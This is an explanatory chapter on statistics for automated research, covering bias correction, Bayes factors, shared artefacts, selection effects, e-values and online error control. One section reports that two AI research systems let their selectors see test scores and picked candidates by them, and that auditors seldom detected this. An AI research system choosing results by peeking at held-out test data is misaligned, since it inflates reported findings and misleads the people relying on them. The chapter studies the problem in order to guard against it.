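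| Batch | Labelled share | True share | Using old error rates | Subtracting old bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Better recipe | 34% | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| New lamp | 22.5% | 10% | 15.6% | 14.5% |

The sensitivity and specificity formula still works when crystals become more or less common, provided that crystals and empty wells look the same as before. It is the better choice when the hand-checked photographs come from an earlier experiment. Correcting with the old bias fails in both batches, because that bias depends on the mix of full and empty wells. Neither correction works with the new lamp, which makes an unchanged recipe look about 50% better.

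Song and colleagues recommend comparing the inputs of the checked and unchecked cases. This could show that the new photographs are brighter, but not whether the classifier makes more mistakes on them. That requires new hand checks, and 100 of them would measure the new bias only to within 3.6 points, so a quick spot check could miss the change. Photographing a reference plate of known wells under both lamps would be a more sensitive test. Replacing the classifier with a newer version also changes the conditions, even if the new version is more accurate.

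### Ranges for single predictions

Prediction-powered inference gives the uncertainty of an average or a coefficient, while conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction. Suppose a model predicts the distance between two parts of a protein, and a laboratory has measured distances for 99 proteins that were not used to train the model. The laboratory sorts the 99 prediction errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 1.8 ångströms. For the next protein, it reports the predicted distance ± 1.8 ångströms.

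That range will contain the true distance at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, if the new protein is exchangeable with the 99. Exchangeable means that any of the 100 proteins was equally likely to be the new one, so its error has a 90-in-100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee is an average over repeats of the whole procedure, and with one set of 99 proteins the true rate could easily be 87% or 93%. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of protein, so the ranges could be too narrow for one family and too wide for another.

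Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If the 99 proteins came from well-studied families and the new ones do not, the errors on the new ones might be twice as large. If the errors are normally distributed, the range would then contain the true distance only 59% of the time, but the output would look the same. Selection can cause a similar problem, for example if a program follows up only the proteins with the most surprising predicted distances.

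### Language models as annotators

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, and a researcher can create a new annotator by rewording the prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes a study's conclusion. They ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then split the texts into two groups, for example by political party or by whether a text contained a certain word. For each of the 2,361 resulting comparisons, they tested for a difference between the groups using the human labels, and again using each set of AI labels.

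| Outcome with AI labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significant difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| No significant difference where human labels show one | 32% | 59% |
| Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Combined risk | 31% | 50% |

The combined risk is half the sum of the other three rows. It gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a difference in the human labels, so the 31% figure is not the share of published findings that would be wrong. GPT-4o was the best of the 18 models, and far stronger ones now exist. But in one task, labels with an F1 accuracy score of 93% still had a risk of 50%.

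Someone who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases, or 70% with only the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

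They also tested 21 remedies. Adding hand-checked labels to the AI labels without correcting the bias left false positive rates of 30% or more. A correction related to prediction-powered inference lowered the rate to about 5% with 100 hand-checked labels, but corrections of this kind also missed many more real differences. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no AI labels gave the lowest combined risk, about 20%.

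That last result puzzled Dallas Card, a computational social science researcher, who responded in an essay, *Language Model Hacking*. In theory, a correction should tend to do better than the human labels alone, and Card wonders whether a few cases distort the average. Card also objects to treating the human labels as the truth and to many of the comparisons. Splitting texts by length or keyword creates groups that probably differ slightly, and the same features can influence the model's labels. Random splits would have been a cleaner test for false positives, since any difference between the groups would then be due to chance. These objections cast more doubt on the error rates than on the finding that conclusions vary with the model and prompt, which Card accepts.

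Later studies have confirmed that variation with newer models. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets under 12 reasonable task designs, three times each. Repeats of the same design agreed closely, but the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. For offensive language, the usual 95% interval, which reflects only the number of tweets, was ±1.5 percentage points. Including the choice of design and model widened it to ±12.8 points.

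Human annotators also responded to changes in the task, but about half as much as the models did. Asking the models for a confidence score raised the share of tweets they labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. The scores were a better guide to whether a model would repeat its label than to whether people agreed with it, so they can't replace hand checks.

Some of the disagreement between model and human labels may come from the texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, crowd workers and three trained coders, who were the authors. Recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the coders. Clearer instructions improved agreement. Nakamura and colleagues conclude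 that researchers should not automatically prefer human labels when the two differ. But agreement on most texts doesn't guarantee the right regression result, because the remaining disagreements may be correlated with the groups being compared.

Comparing several prompts helps find unstable results, but it cannot reveal an error that all the prompts share. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model's estimate of the share of texts opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. The share based on human labels was 67.5%, so averaging the model's estimates would have given a stable answer that was far too low. Having at least two people label a random sample would have exposed the gap, and their disagreement would show how precisely the question can be answered.

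## Turning a measured effect into confidence in a hypothesis

A well-measured effect can still be weak evidence for a hypothesis. Suppose a robot screens a library of compounds for ones that slow an enzyme. The enzyme makes a product that glows, and the robot measures how much each compound dims the glow. In earlier screens, 5% of similar compounds slowed the enzyme, so 5% is a reasonable prior for a new one. A dimmer glow should raise that figure less the more often something other than a slowed enzyme dims the glow.

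### Odds and decibans

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

A result with a Bayes factor of 10 raises the odds from 1/19 to 10/19. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 34%.

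Taking logarithms of Bayes factors lets us add evidence instead of multiplying it. The weight of evidence in decibans is ten times the base-ten logarithm of the Bayes factor. A factor of 10 is therefore worth 10 decibans, a factor of 2 is worth about 3, and evidence against the hypothesis has a negative weight. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, estimates that the smallest change in belief people can notice is about one deciban.

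Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a declassified paper from the Second World War, illustrates the deciban with invented statistics about a man who may have died of heart failure. The evidence is that he died in bed (4.3 decibans), his father died of heart failure (3.8), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10), for a total of 18.1. Adding the prior odds of 1 to 4, or −6 decibans, gives 12.1 decibans, which is odds of about 16 to 1 that he died of heart failure.

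Turing could add the three weights only by assuming that the facts were unrelated both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. In general, the weight of a second piece of evidence has to take the first into account. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the rule, which goes back to Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good:

weight(A and B) = weight(A) + weight(B, given A)

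### How measurement uncertainty weakens the evidence

A hypothesis usually predicts a range of true values, and the instrument adds its own error. The probability of a reading r under a hypothesis H is therefore an average over all the true values x that could have produced it:

P(r | H) = ∫ P(r | x) p(x | H) dx

Here, p(x | H) describes the true values expected under the hypothesis, and P(r | x) describes the instrument's error. Suppose real inhibitors dim the glow by 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between compounds. Other compounds dim it by 0% on average, with the same standard deviation. If all the distributions are normal, averaging over x adds the variances. For a reading of 16% with a standard uncertainty of u points, the Bayes factor is then exp[120 / (36 + u²)].

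| Standard uncertainty of the reading | Bayes factor | Decibans |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 28 | 14.5 |
| 4 points | 10 | 10.0 |
| 8 points | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 16 points | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Software that treated the reading as exact when its uncertainty was 4 points would overstate the evidence almost threefold. In this example, more uncertainty always pulls the factor towards 1. If the two groups of compounds had different spreads, more uncertainty could move the factor for an individual reading away from 1, but noise would still lower the average weight of evidence for a true hypothesis.

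Repeat readings of one compound all measure the same true value, which could belong to either group, so their factors shouldn't be multiplied together. For three readings that average 16%, multiplying would give about 1,000. Averaging them instead reduces u from 4 to 2.3 points, and the formula then gives a factor of 18. More repeats with the same average could not raise the factor above 28.

The weight also varies a lot from one reading to the next. With an uncertainty of 4 points, a real inhibitor yields 17 decibans on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and about 8% of real inhibitors give readings that count against them. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) finds that the mean and variance of the weight are generally similar when the weight is in natural logarithms, and recommends checking the variance before making an important decision.

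### Repeats that share an artefact

Now suppose the software reports only whether each test was positive. Assume for simplicity that a real inhibitor tests positive in every run, and that any other compound has a 10% chance of testing positive in each run. One positive then has a Bayes factor of 1 / 0.1 = 10. Three positives, treated as independent, have a combined Bayes factor of 1,000. The odds become 1,000 / 19, or about 53, and the posterior probability is 98%.

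But some compounds are coloured and absorb the light, so they dim the glow in every run without affecting the enzyme. If 10% of the inactive compounds are coloured, the probability that an inactive compound passes three tests is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1³ = 0.1009

The first term covers the coloured compounds, which always pass, and the second covers the others, which would have to pass by chance all three times. The combined factor is 1 / 0.1009 = 9.9, so the posterior odds are 9.9 / 19 = 0.52 and the posterior probability is 34%. Further repeats shrink only the second term, so the factor can never exceed 1 / 0.10 = 10.

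An independent assay can raise confidence above this limit. Suppose a chromatograph separates the enzyme's product from the test compound and measures the amount of product. Now 10% of inactive compounds pass by chance, whether they are coloured or not. One positive result multiplies the factor by 10, to 99. The odds rise to 99 / 19 = 5.2 and the posterior to 84%.

The same calculation can be done by counting compounds. A library of 2,000 contains 100 real inhibitors, all of which pass every test, and 1,900 other compounds. About 192 of the others pass three glow tests, 190 of them because they are coloured. About 19 of those 192 also pass the chromatograph test, so 100 of the remaining 119 compounds are real inhibitors.

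| Positive results | Posterior if all errors are independent | Posterior with the artefact |
|---|---:|---:|
| One glow test | 34% | 22% |
| Two glow tests | 84% | 33% |
| Three glow tests | 98% | 34% |
| Ten glow tests | over 99.9% | 34% |
| One glow test and the chromatograph | 84% | 73% |
| Three glow tests and the chromatograph | 99.8% | 84% |

One positive result each from the glow test and the chromatograph is stronger evidence than any number of positive glow tests. The first positive glow test adds 7.2 decibans of evidence, the second adds 2.4 and the third only 0.3, while a positive chromatograph result adds 10.

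Multiplying the three factors is an easy mistake because the errors look independent within each group. Among colourless compounds, one false positive does not make another more likely. But "not an inhibitor" covers both coloured and colourless compounds, and a first positive makes it more likely that the compound is coloured. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) describes the general problem, in which two measurements can be independent if a hypothesis is true but dependent if it is false. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Sources can also overlap only in part. Two newspapers that relied on one wire report would be somewhat better evidence than two copies of the same paper, but not as good as two separate investigations.

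The robot's own results would not reveal the artefact, since perfect agreement between repeats looks like reliability. A laboratory can find it by testing compounds known to be inactive and counting how many pass three times in a row. With independent errors, about one in 1,000 should pass, so ten passes among 100 compounds would be a clear warning. Ruling out an artefact takes many more compounds. For glow tests alone to bring the posterior to 95%, the artefact would have to affect fewer than about one in 360 inactive compounds. Showing that with 95% confidence would take more than 1,000 known inactive compounds, with none passing all three times.

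The OPERA experiment in Italy had a shared artefact of this kind when it reported in 2011 that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 kilometres away, had travelled faster than light. A badly connected optical fibre had put its clock out by a steady 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 to the end of 2011, according to *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012). The error affected every neutrino, so collecting thousands of them only made the false result more precise. After correcting the timing, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, found a difference from light's travel time of 6.5 nanoseconds across 15,223 events, with a random uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same underground laboratory, had obtained a result compatible with the speed of light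 from only seven neutrinos.

### When more agreement means less

Extra repeats add nothing in the glow test, but they can lower the posterior in a test that a real effect would sometimes fail. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% of the time for Italian clay. But 1% of pots from either country are contaminated and test positive 90% of the time.

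The probability that the pot is British peaks at 95% after five positives out of five. It falls to 90% after ten out of ten and to 62% after twenty out of twenty. An uncontaminated British pot should have failed about six of those twenty tests, so contamination has become the better explanation. Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups. If one line-up in 100 is biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from a prior of 50% to 95%. This is another reason for an AI research system to treat repeats that agree too closely as a sign of a possible fault.

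Repeating a test with a different instrument is usually better than reusing the same one, but philosophers have found exceptions. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann consider an instrument that is either perfect or gives random answers. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being perfect and otherwise gives a positive 10% of the time. If it tests the hypothesis directly, two positives from the same instrument have a Bayes factor of 26, while one positive from each of two such instruments has a combined factor of only 12. A broken instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the second positive is also evidence that the instrument works.

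This exception depends on the broken instrument giving random results. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that varied evidence is again better than repeating a test when unreliable sources are biased in one direction, as the glow test is for coloured compounds. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, model a biased source that still responds to the truth, and show that repeating a test can be better if the biased source has the larger Bayes factor. A coloured compound gives a positive glow test whether or not it is an inhibitor, so the test's Bayes factor is 1 and the chromatograph is the right choice.

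### Noise in an explanatory variable

Many hypotheses concern how strongly one quantity depends on another, and measurement noise can bias the measured effect itself. Suppose an agent plots a reaction's yield against its temperature and fits a straight line. The true temperatures vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and each degree raises the yield by 1 percentage point. The thermometer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 °C, so the noise variance, 25, is a quarter of the true variance, 100.

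The fitted slope is the covariance of temperature and yield divided by the variance of the temperature readings. Random noise in the thermometer leaves the covariance unchanged on average but raises the variance from 100 to 125. The slope therefore shrinks to 100 / 125, or 80%, of its true value, and the agent finds 0.8 points per degree. Noise in the yield makes the slope less precise but does not cause this bias. As with the misplaced powder, more data would narrow the uncertainty around the wrong value without correcting it.

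Dividing the slope by the share of variance in the readings that comes from real temperature differences, here 0.8, corrects it. A laboratory can estimate this share by measuring the temperature of 50 runs with two separate thermometers and correlating the readings. If the thermometers' noise is unrelated, the correlation estimates the share with an uncertainty of about 0.05. If they share some of their noise, the correlation will be too high, which makes the correction too small.

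Dividing by 0.8 also makes the slope's uncertainty 25% larger. A fitted slope of 0.80 ± 0.10 becomes 1.00 ± 0.125, and including the uncertainty in the 0.8 widens that to ± 0.14. The correction therefore gives a better estimate of the size of the effect but no new evidence that there is one. The uncorrected slope is better for predicting yields from readings of the same noisy thermometer.

With two explanatory variables, noise in one can create a false effect of the other. Suppose hotter runs tend to last longer, with a correlation of 0.6, but only temperature affects the yield. If both variables have the same spread, the same thermometer noise reduces the fitted effect of temperature from 1 to 0.72 and gives duration an effect of 0.17. With enough runs, the false effect will be statistically significant, and an agent may try to explain why duration matters.

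Automated laboratories often record the temperature setpoint instead of a measurement, and the two need different treatment. If the true temperature scatters randomly around the setpoint, a straight line fitted to the setpoints has the right slope on average. Dividing that slope by 0.8 would make it 25% too steep. The agent therefore has to determine whether the temperature column holds setpoints or measurements.

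### The effect and its mechanism

Suppose both assays agree that a compound slows the enzyme. The compound may bind to the enzyme's active site, or its molecules may form clumps that trap the enzyme, which is of little use in drug design. Either mechanism would dim the glow and reduce the product measured by the chromatograph. If 60% of the real inhibitors in the library bind and 40% clump, and this compound has an 84% probability of being a real inhibitor, the probability that it binds is 84% × 60%, or about 50%. Repeating the two assays could raise the 84%, but the probability of binding would never exceed 60%.

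A test of the mechanism has to give different results for binding and clumping. Detergent breaks up clumps, so the robot could repeat the chromatograph assay with detergent added. If 90% of binding compounds still work in detergent and only 10% of clumping ones do, a real inhibitor that passes has a 93% chance of working by binding. King argues that a proposed mechanism should predict observations beyond those that suggested it, including the conditions under which the effect will fail. A system should store the effect and the mechanism as separate claims, each with its own probability.

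The BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole produced a well-known case of a real effect attributed to the wrong mechanism. It detected a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the universe, which its team interpreted as a sign of gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang. The Keck Array, a second set of telescopes, observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency and also detected a signal. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) found no reason to consider either instrument's results more reliable.

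Dust in our galaxy can produce the same kind of pattern, but it is brighter at higher frequencies. Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015), in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*, combined the maps with data from the Planck satellite, which had observed the sky at seven frequencies. They found strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. The Keck result had made the signal more certain without helping to explain it. Lewandowsky, in *The replicated-misinterpretation crisis*, warns of the same problem in psychology, where a consistent result can lead laboratories to repeat the same misreading of it.

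### Are priors arbitrary?

The answer from a Bayesian analysis depends on a prior that someone has to choose, as the enzyme example shows. Critics of Bayesian methods object to this dependence.

| Prior | After three glow tests | After the chromatograph as well |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

In a screen, the laboratory can estimate the prior by counting how many similar compounds worked before, though people may disagree about which compounds count as similar. A new theory may have no such record, so its prior may have to be guessed. Turing put the chance that a cipher followed a certain rule at about one in 5,000,000, and called one of the numbers behind this figure "a complete guess". Three matching messages still made the odds about 60 to 1 in favour. If the guess had been ten times too high, the odds would have been about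 6 to 1. Turing also warned that the calculation left out theories nobody had yet suggested, which correspond to the unlisted phases in the diffraction example.

D'Agostini answers the objection by varying the prior over a believable range and checking whether the conclusion changes. With 40 decibans of evidence, any prior odds in favour of the hypothesis from 1:10 to 10:1 give a posterior of at least 99.9%. With the 20 decibans in the enzyme example, the prior still matters, and researchers could report that only readers whose prior was above 16% should now be at least 95% confident. Researchers could also ask a language model for the prior, although how well models weigh evidence is a separate question.

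Another reply is to report only the Bayes factor, so that readers can apply their own priors. This is useful when readers disagree about the hypothesis but accept the model of the evidence. But the factor depends on that model's assumptions. For the reading of 16% with an uncertainty of 4 points, the factor was 10 because real inhibitors dimmed the glow by 20% on average. If the researcher had expected 30%, the same reading would have had a factor of only 1.8. Similarly, lowering the assumed share of coloured compounds from 10% to 1% raises the factor for three glow tests from 9.9 to 91. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019), which deals with forensic evidence, likewise denies that any piece of evidence has a "true or universal" Bayes factor.

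A range of Bayes factors is therefore more informative. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method for case studies in social science and gives an example with a factor of 20.67 under its standard assumptions. Giving the rival explanation its most favourable assumptions lowers the factor to 2.73. With a prior of 5%, the posterior would be 52% in the first case and 13% in the second. The range also depends on how much weight the researcher gives each piece of evidence. Counting one memo ten times raises the two factors to 2,337 and 143, so readers need to know the weights as well.

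### Severe tests

Frequentist statistics avoids the prior by not assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Instead, it evaluates a procedure by how often it would lead to error. In the version developed by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim is supported when it passes a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. King recommends such tests because they check for the specific ways a claim could be wrong.

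Three glow tests are not a severe test of whether a compound slows the enzyme, because a coloured compound would always pass them. The chromatograph is a much better test because it would catch 90% of coloured compounds. Mayo's approach leads to the same next experiment as the Bayesian calculation without requiring anyone to agree on the 5%, so it is especially useful for designing controls, such as a reference material to check the instrument or a known inhibitor to show that the assay can detect inhibitors.

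As in the search of 10,000 channels, a laboratory cannot tell from a low error rate how many of its positive results are true. Together, three glow tests and the chromatograph let through only about 1% of inactive compounds, but if one compound in 1,000 were a real inhibitor, a compound that passed everything would have only a 9% chance of being real. A defender of severe testing can fairly reply that the error rate describes how well the tests probed each claim and was never meant as the probability that the claim is true. But a laboratory deciding which compounds to pursue needs that probability. For an AI research system that generates thousands of hypotheses with little effort, leaving out the prior is likely to be a bigger mistake than estimating it roughly.

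## Allowing for selection when the system chooses its own experiments

Most of the calculations so far assumed that someone chose the experiments and the number of repeats in advance. A self-driving laboratory makes these choices as the results come in, usually to find the best result. Searching for the best result favours measurements that noise has made look better than they should, and measuring until something looks good can produce an apparent effect where there is none.

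### The luckiest of 100 recipes

Suppose a robot tries 100 recipes that all have a true yield of 50%, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top reading will be about 57.5%. With 1,000 recipes it would be nearly 60%. The usual error bar of ±3 points is misleading for the recipe with the top reading, because it is meant for a recipe chosen in advance.

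Running the winning recipe again removes the excess, because the new noise is independent of the noise that made it win. Four fresh runs would average 50%, give or take 1.5 points. That average has to exclude the winning reading, because combining 57.5% with a single fresh run would still give about 54%.

The repeat also has to avoid the errors that raised the winning recipe's score. If the 36 edge wells of a 96-well plate read 2 points high, the winner will come from an edge well about three times in four, and repeating it in the same well would add the same 2 points again.

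A shrinkage estimate corrects the winner without new measurements by pulling its reading r towards the average m of all the readings:

estimate = m + (r − m) × (S² − u²) / S²

S² is the variance of all the readings and u² is the variance due to noise. In the example both are about 9, so the factor is about zero and the estimate is 50%. If the true yields varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, S would be 5 and the top reading about 62.5%. The factor would then be 16/25 and the estimate 58%, which is the winner's true yield on average.

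Shrinkage corrects too much when one recipe is much better than the rest. If 99 recipes yield 50% and one yields 65%, the formula reduces a reading of 65% to about 53%. A new measurement of that recipe is therefore safer when the laboratory can run one.

### Searches that reuse their test data

Selection also inflates scores when AI systems try to improve themselves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 fresh items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

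Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, so a small fresh sample can be unbiased but too noisy to show whether the instructions improved. Shrinkage also removed most of the average bias, but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings. All the new versions were compared with the same old one, so any error in the old version's score affected every comparison.

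Using fresh data corrected the reported gains, but adding a confirmation step to the search did not lead to better instructions. When the loop chose a version on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, final accuracy was 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower than with the simple rule. Splitting 16 items leaves eight for each step, so this result is weak evidence about laboratories with plenty of data.

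In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined selection in two systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between methods using a validation set and keep a separate test set for the final score. In both systems, the component that selects the best candidate could see the test scores.

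To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate studies, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions. The table shows how often each system chose the candidates with the best and worst training and validation results, in 200 trials per condition.

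| System and candidate | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent Laboratory, best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst | 0% | 49% |

Good validation results paired with a terrible test score are a reason to investigate a study, but they don't justify choosing the study with the worst validation results, as the systems did. Selection inflates the final score more when the scores are noisier. If five methods each have a true accuracy of 80%, the best of their test scores will be, on average, up to 0.5 points too high with 10,000 test items and up to 5 points too high with 100.

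Reading the finished paper hardly helps to detect post-hoc selection. An auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified it with 53.5% accuracy from the papers alone, compared with 50% for guessing, and with 70% accuracy when it also had the logs and code. Both research systems date from 2025, so these percentages may not apply to newer ones, but any system whose selector has access to the test scores is open to the same bias.

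### Data from a few favoured conditions

Choosing experiments adaptively also concentrates the data where the system predicted that experiments would be informative. A formula can fit well there and fail elsewhere. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this to a system that proposes several rival laws and picks the experiments for which their predictions differ most. After each experiment, the system draws random samples from its data with replacement, refits the candidate law to each sample and compares the fits. If the law's form or predictions change a lot between samples, the system marks the law as brittle and goes back to experiments that separate the rivals. Otherwise, it refines the law.

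With GPT-4o-mini, the whole system recovered the correct form of 68% of the laws in a simulated physics benchmark, compared with 25% for the best alternative. On enzyme reactions its lead was much smaller, 35% to 32%. The simulated instruments had no noise, so these results do not show whether the check would catch a lucky reading.

Resampling also cannot supply data from conditions the system never tried. An enzyme's reaction rate rises almost in proportion to the concentration of its starting material at first and then levels off. If every experiment used a low concentration, nearly every resample would fit a straight line, and the system would report the wrong law with high confidence. A few experiments at randomly chosen concentrations would be a better safeguard.

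### Stopping when the result looks good

An agent can also choose when to stop collecting data. Suppose it compares two equally good catalysts, calculates a p-value after each batch of runs, and stops as soon as the value falls below 5%. Each additional check makes it more likely that noise alone will bring the p-value below 5% at some point.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---:|---:|
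| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

With no limit on the number of runs, the agent would always end up reporting a difference. The final dataset would look like one from an ordinary experiment, so a reader would have to know the stopping rule to notice the problem.

An e-value avoids this. It is a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when there is no effect. Suppose the robot tests the two catalysts in pairs and starts with a total of 1. It multiplies the total by 1.4 whenever the new catalyst gives the higher yield and by 0.6 whenever the old one does. If neither is better, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the total does not grow on average.

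The total then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the robot continues. Suppose the robot stops when the total reaches 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average final total would be more than 5% × 20 = 1, but no stopping rule can raise the average of a fair game above its starting value, which is 1 here. The agent can therefore check the total after every pair and stop at any point.

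This test needs somewhat stronger evidence than one with a fixed number of pairs. With 12 wins in 14 pairs, the total is 1.4¹² × 0.6² = 20.4, which is just enough, whereas a test fixed in advance at 14 pairs would accept 11 wins. But nobody has to guess the right number of runs beforehand. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a test of this kind for agents that modify themselves, notes that a fixed number can be too small to find a modest gain or so large that it wastes effort.

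The factors 1.4 and 0.6 are also Bayes factors, comparing a 70% chance of winning each pair with a 50% chance, and as with other Bayes factors, a shared error makes their product misleading. If the new catalyst always sat in edge wells that read 2 points high, it would win about 68% of pairs without being any better, and the product would typically pass 20 within about 50 pairs. E-values allow for repeated looking but not for systematic error. Their guarantee also covers only one comparison, so it no longer holds if an agent picks the best of several candidates and tests it on the same data.

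### E-values for tests that an agent designs

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses e-values to test hypotheses. One language-model agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and a second runs the test on existing data and returns a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value from each test into an e-value, using e = 1 / (2√p) in its published example, and multiplies the e-values. It accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate.

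In that example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein.

| Test | p-value | Factor | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that affect gene activity | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants that alter the protein | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

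The third test returned no p-value, and the published total implies that POPPER treated it as a p-value of 1. With α = 10%, the total had to reach 10, and it did so with the last test. Unsuccessful tests lower the total, so the agent cannot improve its case by running many tests and ignoring the failures.

Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets to remove any real relationships, then counted how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this false positive rate was 8% to 10% on three collections of hypotheses, and POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses on the original data. Combining the p-values with Fisher's method instead, which assumes independent tests and a number of tests fixed in advance, gave false positive rates of 17% to 31%. POPPER had error rates similar to those of nine computational biologists and was almost ten times faster.

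The guarantee depends on the agents designing relevant tests and calculating p-values correctly. When Huang and colleagues removed a component that rejects irrelevant tests, the false positive rate rose to between 13% and 34%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78% on the interleukin-2 hypotheses.

Shuffled data are also an easy case, because shuffling removes indirect relationships between genes along with direct ones. In real tissues, ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes could be active together because both are active in T cells, even if neither regulated the other. The second test would then give a small p-value although the main hypothesis was false. The measured rates of 8% to 10% do not cover this kind of mistake.

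### An endless stream of hypotheses

POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time, but an AI research system may test thousands. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate across a batch of tests, but it requires the batch to be complete, so a system that acts on each result before generating the next hypothesis can't use it.

Alpha-investing, which the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced, treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of the budget, and each discovery earns some back. A later version called LORD sets the p-value threshold for test number t as

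αₜ = γₜ W₀ + (α − W₀) Σ γₜ₋ₛ

where α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the sum runs over the numbers s of the tests that produced earlier discoveries. The weights γ are fixed in advance, get smaller over time and add up to at most 1.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) gives an example with α = 5% and W₀ = 0.5%. The first threshold is 0.00027. A p-value of 0.00009 passes, and this discovery raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The next p-value, 0.048, fails, although it would have passed the usual 5% threshold. Without any discoveries, the threshold for the hundredth test would be about two in a million, so a system that starts with a long run of bad ideas may miss a good one later.

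Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true. The first two rows below follow from that simulation, and the third shows what the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure should find if the system can wait for all the p-values.

| Method | True effects found | False discoveries | False discovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% threshold for every test | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| LORD | 58 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% |
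| Benjamini-Hochberg at the end | about 79 | about 4 | 4.5% |

Deciding immediately therefore has a drawback here. If nothing depends on an immediate answer, it is better to collect the results and judge them together.

### Making every test count

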